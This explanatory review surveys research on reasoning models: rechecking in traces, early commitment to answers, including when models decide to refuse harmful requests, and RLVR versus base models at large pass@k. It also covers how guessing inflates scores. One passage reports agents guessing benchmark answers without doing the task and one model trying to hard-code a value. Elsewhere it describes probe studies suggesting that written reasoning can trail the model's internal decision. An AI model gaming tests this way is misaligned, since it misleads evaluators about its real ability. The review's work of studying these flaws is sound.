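In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every point in a trace where a candidate answer appears, then compared each candidate with the one before it. In more than 90% of cases, a correct answer stayed correct or the model repeated the same wrong answer. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases.

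The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also rechecked more on the easier benchmarks, where there was less to correct.

This is good evidence that most rechecking doesn't produce a new answer. However, the method finds only completed answers, so it misses any approach the model tried and dropped before reaching its first answer. On harder problems, the first answer came later in the trace, and much of the search may have happened before it. The share of checks that change the answer also understates how often a whole trace changes its answer, because a trace may contain many confirmations and only one correction.

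Traces with many checks still seem to be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. With traces written by Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates gave a final accuracy about 4 points higher than training on one. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. The researchers suggest that the longer traces show several routes to the same solution. If so, a model can learn from varied approaches without trying several itself when it answers.

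Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) looked at models' internal states instead of their text. They grouped similar states and tracked how a model moved between the groups as it reasoned. Distilled reasoning models looped back to an earlier group about five times per sample, significantly more often than their base counterparts, and also covered a wider range of states. The wider range suggests some exploration, but a loop could just as well be the model checking the same idea again.

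### The case for real search

The most direct evidence that alternatives help comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to instruction-tuned models built on the same or closely related base models. They used a judge model to detect signs of debate in the traces. After controlling for the problem and trace length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's traces were 21 percentage points more likely to contain a change of perspective than those of its instruction-tuned counterpart. For QwQ-32B the difference was 38 points. Longer traces alone therefore don't explain the extra alternatives.

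Kim and colleagues also tested whether this style of reasoning causes better answers. They found a pattern in the activations of the R1-distilled Llama-8B model that normally appears with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on Countdown puzzles. In these puzzles, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the pattern and fell to 23.8% when they pushed it in the opposite direction.

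The intervention made the model change perspective and backtrack more often, so this is good evidence that the style of reasoning matters. But Countdown is unusually well suited to search because the model can check any candidate with simple arithmetic, like the model in the earlier example that recognises B. It couldn't check an answer about an obscure fact this way. The intervention also increased verification far more than backtracking, so better selection may explain more of the gain than having more options.

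#### Traces whose prospects change

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's chance of success at successive points in a reasoning trace by letting the model finish each partial trace 128 times. It used correct traces on AIME 2024 competition problems, leaving out problems that a model always solved. Across the six models tested, the chance of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of the traces. In 5% to 41%, it fell sharply at some point before recovering. If a model fixed its answer at the start, its chance of success would stay constant throughout the trace.

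These falls are to be expected while the outcome is uncertain, though they surprised Bachmann and colleagues. The chance of success at any point is the average of the chances after everything the model might write next, weighted by likelihood, so possible rises have to be balanced by possible falls. Suppose the chance is 0.5 and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Then 20% of the traces that end correctly will have fallen to 0.2 and recovered.

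The falls are therefore good evidence that these models had not fixed their answers at the start. They don't show that reasoning models search more than other models, because two Llama 3.1 models without reasoning training had sharp falls in 33% and 40% of their traces, compared with 41% and 18% for the two Qwen3 reasoning models.

#### The content of the trace matters

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that cut reasoning traces from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of the trace's length. After each cut, the model had to answer immediately with a single token. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, accuracy was between 31% and 42% with no trace and between 49% and 73% with the full trace. Accuracy rose fastest between 60% and 100% of the trace. The probability of the model's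 final answer also rose as more of the trace was included.

To check that the content caused the improvement, the researchers replaced the traces with other text of the same length. These are the changes in accuracy relative to no trace, across all models and both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
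| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

On these benchmarks, the models clearly use what they have written about the question when they answer it. This doesn't show that listing alternatives is what helps, because a single line of calculation would also help more than random text.

### The case for early commitment

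Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, used a similar method and reached a very different conclusion. They split traces into steps, made the model answer after each one, and recorded the first step after which the answer was right. They counted all later steps as redundant. Across four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500, between 61% and 93% of the steps in correct traces were redundant. The median number of steps needed was one in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and two and five in the others.

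Redundancy fell as problems got harder, but at the highest difficulty level of MATH-500 it was still between 46% and 85%. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same partial traces, redundancy was between 31% and 60%. The gap was widest for Qwen3-30B. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the model's familiarity with its own style, but Qwen3-30B may also be better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini and need less help from the traces.

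The definition may overstate redundancy because it counts every step after the first right answer as redundant, even if later immediate answers are wrong. Suppose a trace has 50 steps, and an immediate answer after each step has an independent 20% chance of being right. On average, the first right answer would come after the fifth step. The trace would then count as 90% redundant, even though four in five of the immediate answers were wrong. Zhai and colleagues also left out traces that ended in a wrong answer, and they didn't test whether the model could answer without a trace.

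Cutting reasoning traces at set points avoids choosing the point of first success. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the places where the R1-distilled Qwen-7B model was most uncertain about its next token. The most common words there included "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", which suggests that the reasoning could branch at those places. On MATH-500, removing everything after the last such place saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four segments saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6%. The last segment of a trace therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, but some of the earlier ones helped.

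#### Answers that appear in the activations first

A model may favour an answer before its text gives any sign of it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations, and compared them with a second language model that read only the reasoning trace.

On MMLU, the probes predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b well before the text revealed them. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer at every step. On GPQA Diamond, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning continued. Using the probes to stop the reasoning early saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

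Difficulty therefore explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A model can often answer an MMLU question from memory, while many GPQA questions need several steps. The kind of model matters too. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), in most traces a single sentence shifts the model towards its final answer. In one Gemma 4 model this often happened after 13% to 23% of the tokens, but in gpt-oss-20b it happened after 43% to 68%.

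#### Why models continue

Zhai and colleagues argue that models write redundant steps because their training rewards only correct answers and never penalises length. In their mathematical model, solving a problem takes K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They state a theorem that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal.

The argument works only if the model can't detect when it has finished, because another attempt might then supply a missing step. A model that could track how many steps had succeeded could stop after the Kth success, which would take K/p attempts on average, and earn the full reward every time. The inability to detect completion would help explain why models recheck answers that are already correct. The argument also assumes that extra reasoning can never undo progress, which is not true of real models. On GPQA Diamond,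 Ballon and colleagues found that 7% to 11% of questions were answered correctly without a reasoning trace but incorrectly with the full one.

### A right answer need not be a settled one

How early a model seems to commit to an answer depends partly on how commitment is defined. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed once its immediate answer is right and stays right for the rest of the trace. By this stricter definition, models doing arithmetic mostly committed near the end, even when they could often give the right answer before they started reasoning. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) similarly dates commitment from the point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes.

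Models can also settle early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got wrong. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already the favourite halfway through the trace and remained so at every later check. In the rest, the model settled on the wrong option in the second half.

Immediate answers also show only what a model would answer now, not what it will answer at the end. Suppose a model has to multiply two long numbers and never makes a mistake. Halfway through, its immediate answer is uncertain because it can't yet give the product, but every continuation will end in the same answer. Conversely, a model may give 12 as its immediate answer every time but end with a different answer in half of its continuations. To measure whether the final answer is still open, researchers have to let the model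 finish its reasoning many times from the same point.

#### Refusals

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) used this method to find out when models decide whether to comply with a harmful request. The study gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests and sampled five traces for each request, then five responses after each trace. An automatic evaluator scored the responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Responses to the same request varied much less once the trace was fixed. In gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003.

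For two of the models, the researchers then selected requests where different traces led to different outcomes, but each trace almost fully determined its outcome. They cut each trace after every sentence and sampled ten completions from each cut. In the R1-distilled Llama-8B model, the variation in outcomes fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

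This is better evidence of early commitment than the drop in accuracy after late restarts that Yang and colleagues reported, because it measures the spread of outcomes directly. But it covers only 32 requests per model, which the researchers chose because the trace mattered. The two models also differ in many ways. For example, gpt-oss-20b learned to reason about safety rules before responding, while the Llama model learned by distillation, which may or may not explain the difference.

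The Llama result also shows that a model can commit to an answer early and still be inconsistent across runs. If the opening sentence determines the outcome and varies from run to run, the model can refuse in one run and comply in the next.

### What a written list of options can show

A list of options in a trace doesn't show how seriously the model considered each one, though the list could influence what the model wrote next. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% from the beginning and did not change.

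In another example, about Python, the model was leaning towards an answer that was correct for an older version of the language. At step 38 its reasoning mentioned the difference between versions, and the reasoning and the probe's prediction moved together to a different option.

Changes of direction in the text carry some information. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were about half as frequent per step in the traces where the probe was confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no reliable link between when a model wrote such a change and when the probe's prediction shifted. In some cases the text seemed to follow the internal change, and in others it came first. Probes also show only that information about the answer is present in the activations, which doesn't prove that the model uses it to decide.

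A trace can leave options out. The model assigns some probability to answers it never mentions, and another run might mention them. Writing down one option can also make the model less likely to consider others. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and had other, mostly stronger models continue them. On GPQA Diamond, the second model reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when it continued from a fifth of the way through the trace, but in only 25% to 50% when it continued from four fifths. Some of this decline probably reflects difficulty, since questions the first model still had wrong late in its trace tend to be harder.

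The number of options in a reasoning trace is weak evidence of how many could have become the final answer. A better test is to remove or replace one option, let the model finish many times, and compare the distribution of answers with the original.

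## Why can a base model overtake a reasoning model when both get many attempts?

With many attempts, pass@k mostly counts the problems that a model solves at least occasionally. RLVR makes models far more reliable on many problems, but it can also remove the small chance that the base model had of solving others, which is enough for the base model to overtake. The effect appears repeatedly in small open models, but researchers disagree about whether it means that RLVR adds no new abilities. Experiments from 2026 suggest that developers can avoid much of the loss by changing how they train models.

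### The crossing curves

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, whose paper won a runner-up award at NeurIPS 2025. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with RLVR versions that other groups had released, on benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per output.

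The RLVR models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them as k increased. The pattern was the same in coding and visual reasoning tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new reasoning abilities.

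The base model's lead was not always large. In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others, as well as on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
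| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model solved about seven fewer problems than the base model on Omni-MATH at k = 256 and five more on MATH500. Models trained with three of the five other RLVR algorithms tested were slightly ahead of the base model on both benchmarks. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by about three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. The trained model therefore fell clearly behind at k = 256 only with longer training, although the pass@k curves could still cross at a larger k.

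### How the curves cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

Imagine a reasoning model that solves 70% of the problems with probability 0.9 and the rest never, and a base model that solves every problem with probability 0.05. Their scores are

reasoning model: 0.7 × (1 − 0.1^k)

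base model: 1 − 0.95^k

| k | Reasoning model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 23 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The reasoning model's score soon reaches its ceiling of 0.7. The base model passes it when 0.95^k falls below 0.3, which first happens at k = 24 (log 0.3 / log 0.95 ≈ 23.5).

Models with the same average success rate can have different pass@k curves. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others would also have a pass@1 of 0.05, but its pass@k would be 0.05 for every k. A model that solves a tenth of the problems half the time and never solves the rest would have the same pass@1, and its pass@k would approach 0.10 as k grows. For a given average, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same success rate, because each equal increase in a problem's success rate p adds less to 1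 − (1 − p)^k than the one before.

At k = 256, the score depends almost entirely on problems with very low success rates. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the chance of solving it within 256 attempts from 23% to 92%. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 makes almost no difference, because 256 attempts are almost certainly enough at either rate. Most of what RLVR improves therefore barely changes the score at this k, while a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it clearly.

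Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, attribute the published crossovers to RLVR pushing success rates towards the extremes, so that the model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. That fits the Minerva results described earlier, where RLVR left more questions with accuracy near 1 and more with accuracy of exactly 0.

### Variety is only part of the explanation

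The model that overtakes can be the one whose answers vary less, so a crossover doesn't prove that the base model's answers vary more. In the example above, the base model overtakes because it has some chance of solving every problem, but its correctness variance is only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on each. The reasoning model's variance is 0.09 on 70% of the problems and zero on the rest, an average of 0.063. If each model has only one wrong answer per problem, the base model also has lower average answer entropy, at 0.20 against 0.23.

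In real models, RLVR usually lowers answer entropy, and a model that tries more different answers has more chances to get one right. But the difference in entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the base model still led when Yue and colleagues matched the two models' entropy.

Formatting can produce a large gap between two models at k = 1 that closes at high k, even if the models don't differ in variety or ability. Suppose a base model works out the right answer in 40% of its runs, but the checker can parse only a quarter of those answers. Its pass@1 is then 10%. Training that fixed only the format would raise pass@1 to 40% and leave pass@256 at almost 100%.

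In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted an output if any of its boxed expressions matched the correct answer. This more lenient rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, and they attribute part of the gain from short RLVR training to better presentation. But formatting can't explain why a trained model falls behind the base model over many attempts. For that to happen, the trained model must lose some successes, or the base model must get credit for some it doesn't deserve, such as lucky guesses.

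### Are the solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that they are. First, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, the RLVR version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved all 19 plus four more. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

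The second is a test of whether the trained model's outputs are improbable under the base model. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 outputs from each model and computed each output's perplexity under the base model, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. The trained model's outputs had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own outputs, so they were fairly predictable under the base model.

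The perplexity test covers only two problems, which is a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide an unlikely step. Suppose the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million. That token adds 13.8 / 1,000 to the average negative log-probability, so perplexity is only about 1.4% higher than if the token were certain, but the base model would write the solution a million times less often. The test is therefore good evidence that the base model assigns high probability to the style of the reasoning, but weak evidence that it could produce the same solutions in a realistic number of attempts.

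The third is a contrast with distillation. The R1-distilled Qwen-7B model scored well above its base model at both small and large k. Yue and colleagues conclude that training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the model new ways of reasoning, which RLVR alone did not. So the crossover is a finding about RLVR, and reasoning at length before answering doesn't by itself cause a model to fall behind its base model.

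A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), also supports the idea that RLVR mostly brings out existing solutions. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But its average success rate on them was already 23.5%, so it often solved these problems despite missing them with greedy decoding, and they could not have revealed a new ability.

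#### Can training reward what a model never samples?

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm in GRPO's family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers.

The proof is hard to apply because a model rarely has a success rate of exactly zero. In the example with the crossing curves, suppose the reasoning model solved each of the remaining 30% of problems once in a thousand attempts instead of never. It would fail all 24 attempts on about 98% of those problems, so the two cases would look almost the same. Even after 256 failures on a problem, the true success rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. A model can also learn something on one problem that helps it solve another, even if it never received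 a reward on the second.

### Does a large k matter?

In the example, the base model needs 20 attempts to match the reasoning model's result from one. Someone or something must then pick out the correct answer. A reliable set of software tests can do this, but a person asking a chatbot a question usually can't. A majority vote wouldn't help either if any wrong answer came up more than 5% of the time. For most everyday uses, the reasoning model is much better despite the crossover.

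This objection is about usefulness, but Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to measure what a model could potentially solve. They reject majority voting for this because it can discard a correct answer. Their conclusion about ability could be right even if nobody wanted to take 128 samples in practice.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raised a different objection. The Decoder quotes him as saying the training sets, MATH and GSM8K, were "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training". He thinks broader conclusions require much larger-scale training. Yue replied that the study focused on RLVR applied directly to base models, whereas OpenAI's models were probably also trained with distillation and fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

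The criticism is fair for the main mathematics experiments, but the coding models were trained on other data and showed the same pattern. None of the experiments came close to the scale of commercial training, though, so they can't establish a limit on RLVR in general.

The tests leave little room for improvement. According to Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, existing base models solve nearly all the problems in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when they get 1,024 attempts. They take this as a sign that current RLVR methods mostly sharpen what models can already do. But when the base model scores almost 100%, a trained model can only match it or score lower, so these tests could hardly show that training added new abilities. They built a harder benchmark for this reason.

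### Problems with many steps

Getting each step right more often can make a long problem solvable in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of a problem with five independent steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, that probability becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, about 70 times as high.

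They say the untrained model fails such a problem in 128 attempts, but it would have a 27% chance of solving it at least once. The argument is more convincing for longer problems. With ten steps, training would raise the chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts from less than 0.1% to about 97%. It would then raise pass@k at every practical value of k, and the base model would overtake the trained one only after an enormous number of attempts, if at all.

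To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbolic calculation, including one based on coded directions and one on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% were solved at least one time in eight afterward. The average success rate on those problems was 60%, far too high to be luck.

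The product of the single-step success rates also predicted success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that RLVR can enable models to solve problems they previously could not, at least within 128 attempts. Some of the gain may come from learning the rules of unfamiliar systems rather than from carrying out familiar steps more reliably. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and most were already instruction-tuned. Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some operations they had been good at.

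Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues ask whether the base model could produce the solution at all within a realistic number of samples. Under that definition, reliably combining known steps counts as a new ability once the problem is long enough that the base model is unlikely to solve it in that many samples.

### Losses can hide gains

A drop in pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities, because the change is the net of problems gained and problems lost. Chen, Zheng and colleagues counted the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes through the data. Before and after training, they sampled 256 answers to each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The base model solved 711 of these problems at least once and never solved the other 265.

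Some changes must be due to chance, since a problem with a low success rate may be solved in one set of samples and not in the next. The table therefore also shows how many changes had several correct answers in the successful set.

| Correct samples in the successful set | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

If training had not changed a problem's success rate, five correct samples would all fall in the later set only about 3% of the time. Among hundreds of problems, a handful of such cases could still arise by chance. The gains are therefore weak evidence that RLVR adds new reasoning ability, although Chen, Zheng and colleagues see them as support for that claim. The losses are much stronger evidence that training changed success rates, because luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

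They attribute the losses to RLVR training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically draws eight samples per problem. Even one success suggests a success rate of around 1/8, at which the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can improve pass@1 but can't noticeably improve pass@256, and it may reduce the model's chances on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

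Chen, Zheng and colleagues then changed the training to concentrate on problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, a standard RLVR method had lowered pass@256 from the base model's 78.5% to 68.7%. The new method kept it at 78.5% while raising pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%. On Minerva, pass@256 with the new method was 81.1%, against the base model's 80.9%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

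This is good evidence that the crossover is at least partly a result of how researchers run RLVR, and that they can largely prevent it. It is weaker evidence that RLVR can go well beyond the base model. The experiment used one 7B model and trained it once with each method.

### Curricula and longer training

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger increase at high k in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model being trained rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the student model on those solutions, then used ordinary RLVR on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated the process three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

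Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but its effect varied a lot. It reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced.

The gain doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a teacher's traces can expand the set of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues used far fewer traces than ordinary distillation, but they didn't report results for the traces without RLVR, so it's unclear how much the traces and RLVR each contributed.

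The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, less than half the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score in Yue and colleagues' tests. A token limit or a formatting problem may have lowered its score. If so, training could have raised pass@256 by helping models finish their answers in an accepted form.

The paper reports that 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable, but some of its numbers also conflict. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lists 86 unsolved problems at the start, while its pass@256 scores imply 53. The curriculum probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

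Results on longer training differ. Pass@256 fell with more training in the experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that sustained training improved reasoning modestly and had a much larger effect on formatting. The developers of ProRL, the model whose token entropy rose while its answer entropy fell, argue that prolonged RLVR expands what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues describe that training as longer and carefully controlled. The number of training steps alone may matter less than which problems the model trains on and what limits the updates.

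### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in 32B models, but even those are small by current standards.

*LUMOS* (2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning in models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 74.3% after RLVR and 17.8% after fine-tuning, but the gap was much narrower at 32B. The paper suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models and mainly improves sampling efficiency in larger ones. The smaller lead over fine-tuning is weak evidence for that, since school word problems are easy for larger models and leave them less room to improve.

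By contrast, in the most relevant result from a production model, reinforcement learning improved both average performance and the best result among several attempts. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports this for a coding model that went through further pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning. The model is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor suggests that the model was learning new solution paths.

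If the argument about multi-step problems is right, we would expect such a gain on coding tasks that take many actions. But a gain at one number of attempts doesn't rule out the base model overtaking the reasoning model at a larger number, and the best result could also improve because the model carries out familiar solutions more reliably.

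## How much of a high pass@k score is guessing?

Guessing can account for most of a high pass@k score when a model is weak and the questions have few possible answers. Nobody knows how large that share is for the models in the dispute over RLVR. People have checked these models' reasoning traces by hand on only a few dozen problems, and the judge models used to check more of them often miss errors.

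### What chance alone would score

Suppose a model ignores the question and picks at random from N equally likely answers. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/N, so the model's pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so N is 1,000.

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
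| 10 (a single digit) | 10% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |

With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

A model that reasons badly can do better than chance, because its mistakes tend to produce plausible numbers. If one in 200 flawed traces ends on the right answer, 1,024 such traces will include at least one right answer 99% of the time. A model can also do worse than chance if it gives the same wrong answer every time, since more attempts don't help.

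Guessing raises pass@k more for models whose answers vary more, so a base model's wider range of guesses could explain some of its lead over its RLVR version at large k.

Some published pass@k scores are below chance. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@32 scores of about 50% to 85% on GPQA Diamond for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Choosing at random among four options 32 times would score 99.99%. If the prompts listed the options, the models must have repeated the same wrong choice on many questions, or often failed to give a valid answer.

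Le and colleagues' training method adds reworded versions of each question to GRPO. One model scored 76.5% with this method, compared with 66.9% with ordinary GRPO. They interpret such gains as better exploration, but on a four-option test a model could gain as much by choosing more randomly.

Tasks for AI agents can be guessable too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search records of agents' runs for flaws, with a sample checked by hand. In CORE-Bench, an agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and report a result. The answer is sometimes a colour or an axis label, and some models guessed that a p-value was "<0.05" without completing the task.

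Mohl and colleagues also describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent's program has to output the right digit. A program that printed a random digit would pass 10% of the time, so pass@22 would be about 90%. One model tried to hard-code a value but failed.

### Why guesses matter more at large k

Lucky answers add little to pass@1 but can account for most of pass@k on hard problems. Let s be the chance that a sample is right through valid reasoning and g the chance that it is right by luck. Lucky answers then make up g / (s + g) of the correct ones. The table compares two problems, both with g = 0.01.

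| | Easier problem (s = 0.5) | Hard problem (s = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky share of correct answers | 2% | 91% |
| pass@1 | 51% | 1.1% |
| pass@256 | 100% | 94% |
| pass@256, valid reasoning only | 100% | 23% |

Most comparisons at large k depend on hard problems like this one, so a small difference in how often two models guess correctly could determine which appears to solve more problems.

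### Guessing from a list

One way to test a pass@k score is to compare it with a method that can't reason. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, took the training problems of MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes, and listed their answers from most to least common. The list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5. Their baseline gives the first k answers on the list to every test problem without reading it. They then rescale a model's score:

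(model's pass@k − list's pass@k) / (1 − list's pass@k)

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than the list, and 1 means that it solved every problem.

Yona and colleagues compared models with the list on 128 problems, using up to 1,000 samples per problem. All eight Pythia models did worse than the list, including the largest, which had 12 billion parameters. Earlier research had reported that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, but that increase may not reflect a hidden ability.

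Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better than the list, but most of its advantage came from the first few samples:

| How the 1,000 answers were chosen | Problems solved | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from the model | 97% | 0.89 |
| 10 samples, then 990 guesses from the list | 91% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 guesses from the list | 73% | 0 |

Replacing the last 990 samples with guesses lowered the pass@k score by six percentage points, or about eight of the 128 problems. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows the answer or can do little better than guess. But the pass@k score can't distinguish a lucky guess from a proper solution, so the comparison doesn't show that the later samples were guesses. A model might solve a problem properly on its 500th attempt, and the list might contain the same answer.

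The list also has an advantage because it never repeats an answer, while a model often does. The information the list takes from the training set mattered less at first, since counting up from 1 worked about as well for roughly the first hundred guesses.

On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, Yona and colleagues used a separate list for each type of question. At large k, the lists beat all four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. One type had only 52 different answers in the training set. On types with thousands of possible answers, the one model they tested did better than the list.

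They also read ten Pythia-12B traces that ended in the right answer to a MATH problem, and found errors in nine. One problem asks how far a cyclist has ridden when he meets a friend. The model derived the equation 10 = 4x and concluded that x was 5, which happens to be the right answer.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since Pythia dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. The baseline is still useful because anyone can apply it to a benchmark with short answers.

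### Checking traces by hand

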